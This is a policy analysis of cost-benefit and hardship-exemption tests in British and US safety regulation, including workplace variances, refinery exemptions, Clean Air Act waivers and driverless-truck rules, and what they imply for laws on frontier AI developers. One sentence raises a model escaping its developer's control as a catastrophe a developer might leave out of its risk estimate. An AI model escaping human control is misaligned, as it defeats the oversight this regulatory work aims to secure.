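Suppose a security measure costs a developer $500 million and cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points over the measure's life. These figures are invented. If L is the loss from the catastrophe, the benefit B is 0.005 × L, and the developer must adopt the measure unless

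$500 million > D × 0.005 × L

When D is 1, the law requires the measure only if the catastrophe would cost more than $100 billion. Raising D to 10 lowers that threshold to $10 billion.

| Loss from the catastrophe | Benefit of the measure | Cost divided by benefit | D = 1 | D = 3 | D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million | 100 | Excused | Excused | Excused |
| $20 billion | $100 million | 5 | Excused | Excused | Required |
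| $60 billion | $300 million | 1.7 | Excused | Required | Required |
| $200 billion | $1 billion | 0.5 | Required | Required | Required |

The first row uses $1 billion of damage, the threshold at which several AI laws and bills start to classify an event as catastrophic. At that size the measure fails by a wide margin, and D would have to be 100 for it to pass. The case for the measure is even weaker at the other common threshold, 50 casualties, because 50 deaths come to about £67 million at HSE's 2003 value.

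The result therefore depends far more on the estimate of the worst case than on whether D is 3 or 10. British guidance mostly keeps D between 1 and 10, but people who disagree about AI can easily disagree about L by a factor of a thousand. A tenfold error in the probability would matter as much as a tenfold error in L.

B should include every catastrophe above the statutory threshold, because the threshold marks only the smallest event the law covers. A developer would naturally propose the threshold as the value of L, since it is the only number in the law, but that would leave out the larger losses. Suppose the measure removes a 0.4-point chance of a $1 billion loss and a 0.1-point chance of a $500 billion loss. The total reduction is still 0.5 points, but the benefit is now $504 million, and the developer must adopt the measure even with D at 1. The rarer event supplies 99% of that benefit.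 Legislators could prevent the mistake by stating in the statute that the threshold is not an estimate of the harm.

When the estimates are this uncertain, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, as in the earlier $300 million example. If honest estimates of L range from $2 billion to $2 trillion, a developer facing a D of 10 and a provision like section 40 could not prove that L was below $10 billion, so it would have to buy the measure.

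In its guidance, HSE accepts that fitting a measure to an existing plant can cost more than designing it into a new one, so the law may require less of the existing plant. A developer that built a poorly protected data centre and then sought an exemption could benefit from this. An AI law could instead require C to be calculated as if the developer had considered the measure before construction, at least where the risk was already known.

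HSE also accepts that it cannot reject a design if the business could not exist in any form without it. HSE can then only ask how to make the design safer. It expects such cases to be rare, but a company whose purpose is to train the most capable models might claim that its case is one of them. The gross disproportion test is therefore better suited to choosing safeguards than to deciding whether a developer should train a model at all.

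Developers might also use HSE's rule on transferred risk. If a measure moves the same hazard onto other people, as when a fan blows factory fumes into the street, HSE subtracts the new risk from the measure's benefit. A developer could say that pausing would transfer risk by letting a less careful rival take the lead. The analogy is weak because the new risk would come from the rival's decisions rather than directly from the developer's measure, and HSE limits the assessment to risks that the firm can control or whose consequences it can mitigate.

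### Rare catastrophes in the official guidance

HSE takes some account of tail risks, meaning very unlikely events with very large consequences. It says that judgements of gross disproportion should reflect the possibility of many people dying at once, because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. It also acknowledges that estimates are usually least certain for these events. A higher D is meant to partly offset that uncertainty, and HSE expects firms to test how far their conclusions depend on their assumptions.

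But the guidance has not always been consistent. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn HSE document on major chemical hazards, stated a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risks. If a plant put no individual at high risk but could kill many people at once, HSE encouraged its operator to make inexpensive improvements voluntarily. AI can likewise pose a small risk of death to each of a very large number of people.

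One of HSE's examples shows how poorly the formula can match intuition. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* calls it obviously proportionate to spend £1 million to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people, but does not give the chance of the explosion. At the frequency HSE assumes for its chemical plant, preventing those deaths would be worth about £50,000 over 25 years. Even with D at 10, the limit would be about £500,000, so the firm would not have to spend the £1 million. Counting injuries and damage would raise the limit, though perhaps not to £1 million.

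That result isn't necessarily wrong, because £1 million might save more lives elsewhere. But it suggests that a factor of 10 is a modest allowance for catastrophe. A legislature that wanted stronger protection could add a minimum standard that applies regardless of cost, like adequate protection in the US nuclear rule.

HSE expects firms to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm. For an unlikely but foreseeable event, such as an earthquake, it looks at how bad the consequences would be. A developer might accept that theft of its model weights is foreseeable but deny that a model escaping its control is. An AI statute would do well to list the events a developer must consider, so that the developer could not leave the worst ones out of B.

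### Is the test too vague, or too strict?

The vagueness objection has some force, since breaking the duty is a crime and neither the courts nor HSE can give an employer a definite value of D. HSE's main reply is that an employer that follows accepted good practice does not usually have to calculate anything.

Judging a firm by industry practice works less well for frontier AI, where developers have had only a few years to establish standards. HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may not be good enough. If every developer had the same weak protection against insiders, a regulator would need to look beyond industry practice.

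Good practice can also become too rigid, according to the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which the British government commissioned from the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton. The taskforce describes a reactor design that puts the spent-fuel pool on an upper deck, as is standard abroad. Some inspectors objected, citing a limit on lifting heights at Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp structure. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense.

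Economists have a more basic objection to the multiplier. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure is justified only if it is worth at least what it costs, whereas a gross disproportion test can require one worth far less. The abstract of *ALARP*, a paper on the principle's meaning, describes this as an apparent conflict that needs resolving. If D is 10, a firm may have to spend £10 million on £1 million of safety, when the same money could prevent more deaths in a hospital or on the roads.

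HSE says a bias towards safety compensates for imprecise estimates, which means D is partly there in case B is too low. That justifies some multiplier when B is a rough best guess, but the justification is weaker when the analyst has already used pessimistic assumptions, because D then adjusts for the same uncertainty a second time. An AI regulator could avoid this by estimating the full range of losses and using a D close to 1, or by using a simple central estimate and a much larger D.

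The taskforce reports that in nuclear regulation, people have in practice used a D of 10 when a proposed installation poses the highest risk the regulator would normally accept in a new one, and a D of 1 when the risk is at the level where the regulator stops pressing for improvements. D is less arbitrary this way because it falls as the risk falls, but it depends on where the regulator sets the two levels. The taskforce thinks some of these levels are far too low. For radiation doses to the public in normal operation, the lower level is 0.02 millisieverts a year, while the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 from all sources.

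The taskforce also doubts the legal basis for the word "gross". In *Baker v Quantum* (2011), Lord Mance of the Supreme Court called the phrase "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, which requires only what is reasonably practicable. Lawyers disagree about whether that remark binds other courts. The taskforce goes too far when it says that other countries do not use the concept and that Britain is an outlier, since the EPA's old "wholly disproportionate" test was very similar.

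Regulators may also lack the expertise to judge these claims. Placing the burden of proof on the firm partly addresses this, because the regulator then has to check a calculation rather than produce one. The taskforce found that nuclear firms rarely calculate costs properly and often add unnecessary protections, because arguing with the regulator looks like more work. It also criticises regulators for rejecting proposals without explaining what would be good enough. But firms with enough expertise can win these arguments. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for less demanding earthquake protection at a new facility.

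Frontier developers seem unlikely to be as timid as the firms the taskforce describes, because they know more about their models than any regulator and lose a lot of money when a release is late. An AI regulator would probably have more trouble with developers' confident calculations it could not check than with developers that quietly overspent on safety. It would need staff or independent verifiers who could challenge developers' estimates of B and especially L.

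The taskforce recommends replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate". Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, says the proposed test is the same in substance as one his law firm, Burges Salmon, had submitted, and would affect industries well beyond nuclear power. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* quotes the Treasury as saying the government is taking forward all of the taskforce's recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027.

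The new test would lower D and also make it relevant whether a measure might prevent "a desirable activity" from taking place, entirely or in part. This factor would bring in the product's value to the public, which HSE's present rules largely exclude. In the AI example, a developer could then argue that the $500 million measure would delay a useful model.

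## What keeps hardship variances rare, and what makes them common?

Hardship variances tend to stay rare where a firm must provide equal protection by another method, or must prove a physical obstacle that anyone can inspect. They can become common where an official may excuse a firm for "hardship" or "unavailability" without a fixed measure of either. OSHA won't accept lack of money as a reason for a variance, but the EPA excuses small oil refineries from a renewable-fuel requirement for hardship. The EPA granted full or partial relief on 186 of the 231 petitions it decided between August 2025 and August 2026.

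| Procedure | What someone must show | Who decides | Conditions and time limit | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA temporary variance | Staff, materials, equipment or building work unavailable in time | OSHA | Interim protection; one year, renewable twice | OSHA lists grants one by one |
| OSHA permanent variance | Equal or greater safety by another method | OSHA | Notice to workers; no fixed end | OSHA lists grants one by one |
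| "Structurally impracticable" (disability access) | Terrain prevents full access | The builder, then a court if someone sues | Partial compliance still due; no fixed end | No applications to count |
| Small-refinery exemption | "Disproportionate economic hardship" | EPA, after consulting the Energy Department | Limit on refinery size; one year, with no cap on repeats | 186 of 231 petitions in the latest four rounds |
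| Clean Air Act, section 112(i)(4) | Technology unavailable, and a national-security interest | The President | Two years, renewable | Seven times in 2025, never before |
| Relief from truck-safety rules | Likely equal or greater safety | The federal trucking regulator | Equipment and reporting conditions; three months or five years, renewable | For driverless trucks, a refusal, then waivers and an exemption |

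### Workplace variances

An employer can get a temporary variance from OSHA only if it cannot finish construction by the date a new standard takes effect, or if staff, materials or equipment are temporarily unavailable. Suppliers can confirm that a part is out of stock, so OSHA does not have to rely on the employer's word. The employer must also start a programme to comply as quickly as possible.

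OSHA's *How to Apply for a Variance* lists circumstances that count against an application, including asking for an outright exemption, applying for a temporary variance after the standard has taken effect, and contesting a citation under the same standard. These conditions make it hard for an employer to wait for an inspector to find a violation and then claim that compliance was impracticable.

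An employer seeking a permanent variance must tell its workers about the application and their right to take part. Those workers bear the risk and often know whether the alternative method works. OSHA allows a true exemption only for national defence. If the exemption lasts more than six months, the employer must notify workers and offer a public hearing.

A permanent variance saves an employer money only if the employer has found a cheaper way to provide the same protection, and nobody has much reason to object to that. Employers who want to spend less by protecting workers less gain nothing by applying. OSHA's lists of individual variances don't include an approval rate to compare with the refinery figures, so the main reason to think these variances are rare is the terms for granting them.

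### "Feasible" in the Cotton Dust case

An employer that finds a standard too expensive has to challenge the standard itself, and the Supreme Court has limited that challenge too. In 1978 OSHA set limits on cotton dust in mills. The dust causes byssinosis, or "brown lung", which can permanently disable textile workers. The industry argued that OSHA first had to show a reasonable relationship between the health benefits and the costs.

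In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the Court rejected that argument by five votes to three. Congress had told OSHA to choose the standard that best protected workers' health "to the extent feasible", and Justice William Brennan read "feasible" as "capable of being done". He reasoned that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits and had put workers' health above every consideration except those that would make protecting it unachievable.

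Cost and benefit still matter in other ways. OSHA had to show that the textile industry could afford the standard, and the Court accepted its finding that the industry as a whole would stay profitable. An appeals court had already held that a standard can be feasible even if it threatens some companies' survival. In the 1980 Benzene case, a Supreme Court plurality required OSHA to find a significant risk before setting such a standard. The law therefore sets a minimum risk and a maximum burden, but OSHA does not weigh one against the other. It considers economic impracticability once, for a whole industry, and a single mill cannot reopen the question because it is struggling.

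That approach would be harder to apply to frontier AI. The textile industry survives if a few of its many mills close. But if only five companies train the most capable models and two of them cannot afford a safeguard, their lawyers will say that the industry cannot afford it.

Justice William Rehnquist complained in dissent that the phrase "to the extent feasible" had allowed members of Congress who disagreed about cost to vote for the same words. His criticism of the drafting was fair, since it took eleven years and a Supreme Court case to settle what the phrase meant.

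### Buildings on difficult ground

The Americans with Disabilities Act requires new shops, hotels and offices to be accessible unless the owner can show that this is "structurally impracticable". The Justice Department's regulations confine that phrase to rare cases in which unique features of the terrain prevent accessible design. An owner might qualify if the building has to stand on stilts in a marsh, but not just because a ramp is expensive.

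Even an owner building on the marsh must make the building as accessible as the terrain allows. If wheelchair access is impossible, the building must still be accessible to people who use crutches or who are deaf or blind. Under a similar rule, a frontier developer would still have to protect its model weights as well as it could, even though nobody can yet reach RAND's Security Level 5 (SL5).

The builder can rely on this exception without anyone's permission, but has to prove the claim if someone sues. That should discourage abuse, because the court can still inspect the marsh. A developer's reasons for omitting a safeguard could be much harder to check a year later, after the developer has replaced both the model and the servers.

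Congress was more lenient about existing buildings. Their owners have to remove barriers only where this is "readily achievable", a test that depends on cost and the owner's resources. The strict rule applies to builders who can still change their plans.

### Small refineries and undefined hardship

The Renewable Fuel Standard requires refiners to blend renewable fuel into what they sell or buy credits from companies that do. Congress exempted small refineries until 2011 and then let them petition for an extension because of "disproportionate economic hardship", a term it did not define. A refinery counts as small if it processes no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day on average. EPA's *August 31, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) notes that large multinational companies own many of these refineries.

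The Energy Department scores each refinery on two scales, one for disproportionate effects and one for threats to the refinery's viability. In some decisions before 2016, a refinery had to exceed the threshold on both. In a statement accompanying a spending act, Congress then directed the department to recommend a 50% exemption if a refinery exceeded either threshold. The EPA granted a full exemption whenever the department's findings supported a 50% exemption.

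| Fuel year | Exemptions granted | Administration that granted them |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 24 | Obama |
| 2012 | 23 | Obama |
| 2013–2015 | 7 or 8 a year | Mainly Obama |
| 2016 | 19 | Mainly Trump, first term |
| 2017 | 35 | Trump, first term |
| 2018 | 31 full; later, 3 half | Trump, first term; the 3 in his second |
| 2019 | 25 full, 4 half | Trump, second term |
| 2020 | 7 full, 17 half | Trump, second term |
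| 2021 | 15 full, 10 half | Trump, second term |
| 2022 | 6 full, 16 half | Trump, second term |
| 2023 | 7 full, 19 half | Trump, second term |
| 2024 | 6 full, 22 half | Trump, second term |
| 2025 | 18 full, 11 half | Trump, second term |

The second-term figures combine four rounds of decisions. EPA decided 175 petitions in August 2025 (EPA, 2025), 16 in November (EPA, 2025), six on 3 August 2026 (EPA, 2026) and the last 34 on 31 August. Together, these decisions excused refineries from obligations equal to about eight billion credits. The earlier exemptions were also large. The 31 for 2018 removed 7.4% of that year's national requirement, or about 1.43 billion gallons, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *EPA refinery exemptions reduced renewable fuel blending requirements in 2018*.

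President Biden's EPA reached the opposite result under the same statute. In 2022 it denied 105 petitions from 39 refineries, including the 31 for 2018 that the agency had granted earlier. It reasoned that refineries recover the cost of credits through the price of their fuel, so the duty does not cause any of them disproportionate hardship. It denied another 26 petitions in 2023.

The D.C. Circuit vacated the 2022 denials in 2024. It held that the EPA had considered only the cost of compliance, when the statute also required it to consider other economic factors. The court also found that a refinery did not have to show that the fuel programme was the sole cause of its hardship, and that the EPA had failed to prove that each refinery recovered its full costs. *EPA reconsiders 13 previously denied SRE petitions* (Voegele, 2025) counted 152 petitions awaiting a decision in February 2025.

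The Supreme Court had already ruled in *HollyFrontier v. Renewable Fuels Association* (2021) that refineries could receive the exemption again after going without it. Biofuel producers had argued that a refinery could not "extend" an exemption that had lapsed, but six justices disagreed. Justice Neil Gorsuch compared the refinery to a student who asks for an extension after missing a deadline. Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented, agreeing with the producers. On her reading, a refinery that had to comply for even one year would have lost its eligibility for good, so the number of exempt refineries could only have fallen.

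The EPA still believes that refiners generally pass the cost of credits on to customers, but says it lacks the market data to measure this for each small refinery. The Energy Department therefore scores viability as if refineries pass on none of the cost, which the EPA admits probably overstates their costs. The details for each refinery are in confidential appendices, so biofuel producers cannot easily challenge them.

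The word "disproportionate" also makes hardship easier to show. The EPA takes disproportionate hardship to mean financial difficulty that is too large compared with what other refineries face. Under a comparative test, some firm is always worse off than the rest, even if every firm can afford the duty. If a law required every frontier developer to build the same secure facility, the smallest could claim disproportionate hardship even if its model was as dangerous as the others'.

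### The presidential exemption for toxic air pollution

Section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act seems much stricter. The President may exempt a plant from limits on toxic air pollutants only if the technology to meet them is not available and an exemption is in US national-security interests. This is pattern (c). According to *A Free Pass to Polluters*, a page from the environmental group NRDC, no president had used the power before 2025, and President Trump then used it seven times in one year.

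On 12 March 2025, while it reconsidered the underlying rules, the EPA invited plants to apply by email and explain why they met the two conditions, according to its *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information*. The deadline was 31 March, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Invokes National Security to Delay Mercury and Air Toxics Standards*.

On 8 April Trump exempted 68 coal-fired power plants from stricter limits on pollutants such as mercury and arsenic. He issued four more proclamations in July. Law360's *Trump Air Emissions Carveouts Cloud The Regulatory Picture* (2025) lists them as covering coal plants, chemical manufacturers, medical sterilisation facilities and processors of taconite, an iron ore. The July coal proclamation exempted three more facilities. All the exempted coal plants must still meet the older, weaker limits.

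The published findings were brief. On the first condition, the April proclamation by Trump (2025) states, "The technology to implement the Rule is not available." It also cites "severe burdens" on coal plants, which is an argument about economic impracticability, though the statute requires a technical one. The new limits would not apply until July 2027, so Trump was also predicting what technology would be available more than two years later. His exemption runs from that date to July 2029, and he or a successor could renew it.

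Critics dispute the finding itself. NRDC's *Trump Proclamation Exempts Nation's Dirtiest Coal Plants* claims that many of the exempted plants and units had already met the new limits with existing equipment. EDF, another environmental group, reviewed records the government later released and concluded that coal plants could comply with available technology. Both groups campaign against the exemptions, but anyone can check their claim against the plants' emissions. If it is correct, the finding was false for at least those plants.

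Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, has asked a court to invalidate the April proclamation. The organisation argues in its complaint that Trump exempted plants to spare them the cost of compliance while his administration worked to repeal the standards.

The administration has a better argument on national security, since the armed forces and much of the economy depend on reliable electricity. But that argument supports exempting a plant only if the grid needs it and the new limits would force it to close. By NRDC's count, owners had already announced plans to retire 41 units at 19 of the plants, or to stop burning coal in them, by 2029. The administration might reply that those were the plants it most wanted to keep open.

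### How a developer could plead national security

A frontier developer could make this argument more easily than the owner of a coal plant could. It could point to military uses of its models and say that any delay would help China. A president who wanted to excuse a developer could easily find a national-security reason.

National security can also be a reason to refuse an exemption. Exempting a developer from a duty to protect model weights could let foreign intelligence services steal the model. A clause that refers only to "national security interests" lets the official consider the benefit of faster development and ignore the danger of theft.

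OSHA's national-defence variance sets a higher standard, because applicants must show that compliance would seriously impair the country's defence. A developer might show that a safeguard slows its work for the military and still not meet that standard.

### Aurora's driverless trucks

When a truck stops on a highway shoulder, federal rules require the driver to put out warning triangles or flares within ten minutes, some of them about 100 feet away. A truck with nobody aboard cannot comply. In 2023 Aurora and Waymo, which were developing AI systems to drive trucks, asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) to accept flashing lights on the cab instead.

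The companies said compliance was "not feasible" without a human on board. But they could have complied by putting someone in the truck, though the product would have lost much of its appeal. Similarly, a developer that cannot secure a model can decline to train it.

By law, FMCSA could grant an exemption only if it would probably be at least as safe as the existing rule. In FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024), the agency refused, partly because the evidence was thin. Waymo tested 48 drivers on a closed track. At a curve in daylight, all 12 drivers noticed the truck with triangles, but only nine of 12 noticed the one with beacons. Aurora observed more than 7,000 passing vehicles on a Texas highway, but used the beacons for only about 64 minutes. The beacons drew slightly more responses overall but did worse than triangles in five of eight combinations of road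 and lighting. Neither study measured how drivers reacted to a stopped truck with no warning device.

FMCSA also objected to the breadth of the request. The companies wanted relief for every operator of self-driving trucks and for "any configuration of similar effectiveness". The agency thought it could not monitor such a loose standard, and said applicants could reapply for better-defined beacons, used by named companies in particular places.

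Aurora sued instead. In October 2025 it reached a settlement with the Trump administration, according to Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks*, and received a three-month waiver. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) sets out the conditions:

- The beacons had to be amber, at least 100 inches above the ground, and connected to more than one power source.
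- Trucks had to operate mainly on interstate highways and could not carry passengers or hazardous materials.
- Operators had to report a crash within five days if the beacons were on or should have been, and report on the beacons' performance after each term.
- An operator also had five days to tell FMCSA if it concluded that the beacons were no longer as safe as the usual devices.

FMCSA promised to reissue the waiver unless an operator broke the conditions or a safety problem emerged. Any other company with trucks able to drive themselves under set conditions could join by certifying its compliance and start within one business day. The waiver could therefore cover about as wide a range of companies as the original request, though it was much more specific about equipment.

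During the first three months, 34 Aurora trucks drove more than 500,000 miles. The beacons were on for nearly ten hours in total, with no reported faults or crashes, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor* (2026). That is too little use to learn much about rare accidents. If no crash occurs in t hours, the usual 95% upper limit on the crash rate is roughly 3/t, so ten hours without a crash cannot rule out a rate of 0.3 crashes an hour, or one every 3.3 hours of use. FMCSA had better evidence from studies in which passing drivers began to brake or change lanes farther from the truck when they saw beacons than when they saw triangles.

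On 7 October 2026 FMCSA granted a five-year exemption that is also open to other companies. The exemption cut the time allowed for activating the beacons from ten minutes to five and required annual reports, according to The Trucker's *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026).

Opponents asked what would happen if a truck ended up on its side. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) quotes the agency's reply that it had "no data suggesting" such failures were more common with beacons than with triangles. FMCSA had counted missing data against the applicants in 2024, but on this point it now did the opposite under the same statutory test.

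The public had little chance to stop the waiver in court. Kostas Giannoulias, who hauls freight by van in Texas and Oklahoma, asked a federal appeals court to suspend it. FMCSA replied that his chance of encountering a disabled Aurora truck was too speculative for him to sue. The court denied his request on 5 October. People exposed to a small risk of an AI catastrophe could face the same objection if they challenged a developer's exemption.

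Aurora expects to have 30,000 driverless trucks by 2030, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. At the rate of use in the trial, their beacons would be on for about 35,000 hours a year. A House bill would permit the beacons permanently. This follows ACUS's advice to revise a rule when many firms need the same waiver, but it would also stop FMCSA from banning the beacons later, even if they proved unsafe.

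### Which features go with restraint

The narrow procedures all require some protection to remain. An employer with a permanent variance must keep its workers equally safe, and a builder on a marsh must still provide whatever access the terrain allows. By contrast, a refinery with a full exemption has no renewable-fuel obligation for that year, and an exempted coal plant has to meet only the older limits. The narrow procedures also rule out the firm's finances as a reason for relief. Firms can make that claim more often than any other, and regulators have the most trouble checking it.

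Aurora's case suggests that an equal-safety test improves applications more than it blocks them. FMCSA's refusal led to precise equipment standards and new evidence. But the test did not prevent the agency from judging the remaining gaps in that evidence more leniently under a new administration.

A two-part test also restrains officials less than it seems to. The number of refinery exemptions rose after Congress let one score replace two, which fits the idea that a two-part test is stricter. But section 112(i)(4) also has a two-part test, and Trump declared both parts met for 68 plants at once. Such a test probably works better when someone other than the official who wants to grant the exemption has to examine the evidence.

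These comparisons cover only a few cases, and other differences could explain the results. OSHA protects workers from injury, while the fuel programme also serves farm and energy policy, so officials may feel freer to bargain over it. Statutory wording can't explain everything, since officials granted 35 exemptions under the refinery clause for one year and refused every request a few years later. Presidents left Section 112(i)(4) unused for decades before 2025, so past restraint is weak evidence of how a future president will use such a clause.

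The number of firms may matter too. OSHA regulates millions of workplaces and could hardly negotiate with each one. Only 34 refineries petitioned for 2025 exemptions, and each could describe its difficulties in detail to the EPA and to its own members of Congress. There are far fewer frontier AI companies, and most already deal directly with the White House.

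## Have claims of impracticability delayed rules, and were they true?

Claims of impracticability have delayed limits on car pollution by five years or more and an automatic braking system for American trains by up to five years. Many of the firms were right that they could not comply safely or fully by the original date, but they were usually wrong if they meant that nobody could ever comply. Forecasts of compliance costs have been too high more often than too low, but by less than the most famous examples suggest.

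| Requirement | Original date | Date it took full effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons from cars, 0.41 grams per mile | 1975 models | 1980 models | 5 years |
| Carbon monoxide from cars, 3.4 grams per mile | 1975 models | 1981 models; 1983 for those with waivers | 6 to 8 years |
| Nitrogen oxides from cars, 0.4 grams per mile | 1976 models | 1994 models | 18 years |
| Automatic braking on railways | End of 2015 | End of 2018; end of 2020 for railways that qualified | 3 to 5 years |

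### The 1975 car standards

In 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that cars, from the 1975 model year, emit at least 90% less unburned hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed, and stay within the new limits for 50,000 miles. Congress knew that no carmaker could do this yet, and wanted to force the industry to develop the technology. It had reason to doubt that carmakers would do so voluntarily. According to the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the Justice Department had sued the four largest manufacturers in 1969, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls.

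Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned that the Clean Air Act bill of 1970 "could prevent continued production of automobiles". The Cry Wolf Project, a campaign, includes his remark in *Clean Air Act of 1970*, its collection of similar industry warnings.

Congress did provide a way out. The EPA could suspend the standards for one year, but only if it found all of the following:

1. The suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
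2. The manufacturer had made all good-faith efforts to comply.
3. The manufacturer had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough.
4. Studies by the National Academy of Sciences, and other information, did not indicate that the technology was available.

This follows pattern (c) but adds a test of effort and an independent check. The EPA had to decide within 60 days. Volvo applied on 13 March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors (GM) soon followed. On 12 May, 60 days after Volvo applied, the EPA refused all five.

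The evidence was awkward for the agency. It had data on 500 test vehicles, of which only one had met the limits and none had run for 50,000 miles. The EPA therefore relied on a forecast:

Emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The most promising device was the catalytic converter, which uses a metal catalyst to burn off pollutants in the exhaust. Converters wear out, so one would expect the deterioration factor to be above 1. For Ford's cars, the EPA calculated an average factor of 0.80 for hydrocarbons, meaning the cars would get cleaner with age. The Academy had used 2.5. A car that emits 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles by the EPA's factor, well within the limit of 0.41, but 0.75 grams by the Academy's, almost twice the limit.

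The EPA's forecast for GM was even bolder. The agency used emissions from GM cars without a converter to estimate how the cars would perform with one made by Engelhard, a supplier.

### Which mistake would be worse?

In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA. The judges rejected the carmakers' argument that a technology was "available" only if it already existed when they applied, and held that the EPA could take account of likely progress in the two years before production. But because the companies had produced test results that showed failure, the agency had to show that its method of predicting success was reliable, and the judges seriously doubted that it was.

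The court also compared the two mistakes the EPA could make. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued that refusing a suspension was safer because the companies could apply again if the technology turned out not to work, whereas an unnecessary suspension would be hard to reverse.

The judges disagreed. A one-year suspension would add little pollution, because 1974 cars already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbons and 69% less carbon monoxide than cars without controls. Wrongly refusing the suspension could disrupt an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs. It could also punish the best-prepared company. Ford was ahead of GM in developing converters, so if the EPA later relaxed the standards at the last minute, Ford would already have built cleaner cars that drove less well, while GM could sell cars that drove better. A late exemption from an AI security rule could similarly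 hurt a developer that had already paid for a secure data centre.

A simple inequality captures the court's reasoning, although the judges did not write one down. Let p be the chance that the firms cannot comply, X the damage from wrongly refusing them relief and Y the damage from wrongly granting it. Refusing is better only if

p × X < (1 − p) × Y

Suppose that wrongly refusing an exemption would cost $10 billion and wrongly granting one would cost $100 million. The regulator should then refuse only if the chance that the technology won't work is below about 1%. For a dangerous AI model, wrongly granting the exemption might do more damage. If wrongly excusing a safeguard would cause $5 billion of expected harm, and wrongly insisting on it would cost $1 billion in lost business, the regulator should refuse unless the chance that the safeguard is impracticable is above about 83%. *International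 Harvester* is therefore a weak precedent for generous exemptions in AI, because the court's leniency depended on a year's delay doing little harm.

The ruling also weakened the separation between the parts of the statutory test. Congress had listed the public interest and the availability of technology as separate conditions. The court acknowledged this, but let the economic consequences of a mistake affect how much proof the companies had to provide that the technology was unavailable.

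### What was feasible in 1973

William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's administrator, held more than two weeks of new hearings and granted the suspension on 11 April 1973. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reproduces his reasons. He considered separately whether carmakers could build prototypes that passed, whether they could mass-produce the cars, and whether the converters would work for ordinary drivers.

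The companies' claim had become weak as it applied to prototypes. Six cars from GM's latest test fleet had completed 50,000 miles, after which three met the standards and two more almost did. Ruckelshaus found that models accounting for 66% of sales would almost certainly pass, but he was less sure about the rest. Cars with rotary, diesel or stratified-charge engines (which burn an uneven mixture of fuel and air) could also meet the limits, but the industry could not switch most of its production to them in time.

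Cost was not a serious obstacle either. The Academy estimated that the controls on a 1975 car with a converter would cost about $160 more than those on a 1973 car. The catalyst accounted for $57 of that.

The companies' best argument was the difficulty of mass production. The industry would have to install more than ten million converters in one year, with almost no experience of making or handling them. To meet the deadline, carmakers had committed to factories and tools before finishing the designs, and had given up their usual practice of trying new technology on a few models first. Ruckelshaus wrote that he might have discounted these warnings if they had come only from carmakers. But two suppliers, Walker Manufacturing and W. R. Grace, also expected production problems, even though they stood to gain financially from selling parts as soon as possible. Ruckelshaus made his decision because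 of the risk of stoppages and layoffs.

He was less persuaded by the claim that frequent converter failures would leave carmakers with ruinous warranty bills. Chrysler reported failure rates of up to 40% in its tests, but it ran its test cars under conditions that broke components about ten times as often as normal driving. Some converters that carmakers counted as failures still removed most of the pollution.

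Ruckelshaus suspended the standards for a year but set other limits in their place. In California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, the limits were strict enough to require converters on every new passenger car, which gave the companies their trial run. Elsewhere he roughly halved the 1974 limits, and he thought carmakers could meet the new limits on most models without converters.

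About 85% of all 1975 cars had catalysts, according to *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004). Petrol had become expensive after the oil embargo, and converters let engineers tune engines for fuel economy again. Estimates of a buyer's net saving range from $65 to $310. The Congressional Record's *Clean Air Act* (1975) includes a *Science* article reporting that GM had called catalysts on its 1975 models "really out of the question" two years earlier, but by March 1975 GM had them in 85% of its cars.

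The fears about mass production therefore look exaggerated. The carmakers' other claim is harder to judge. The 1975 cars had to meet only the interim limits, so nobody found out whether a whole year's production could have stayed below 0.41 grams per mile for 50,000 miles.

### How one year became six

Congress had allowed a single one-year suspension and intended the 1976 deadline to be absolute. But by March 1975 the carmakers had won two reprieves, were asking for a third, and wanted a five-year freeze. President Ford first offered to fix the limits at California's levels in exchange for a promise of better fuel economy. He later proposed keeping the existing national standards through the 1981 model year, according to a statement in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library.

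In 1977 Congress moved the hydrocarbon standard to 1980 and the carbon monoxide standard to 1981. Chen and colleagues report that the EPA then granted carbon monoxide waivers for about a third of all petrol cars in the 1981 and 1982 model years.

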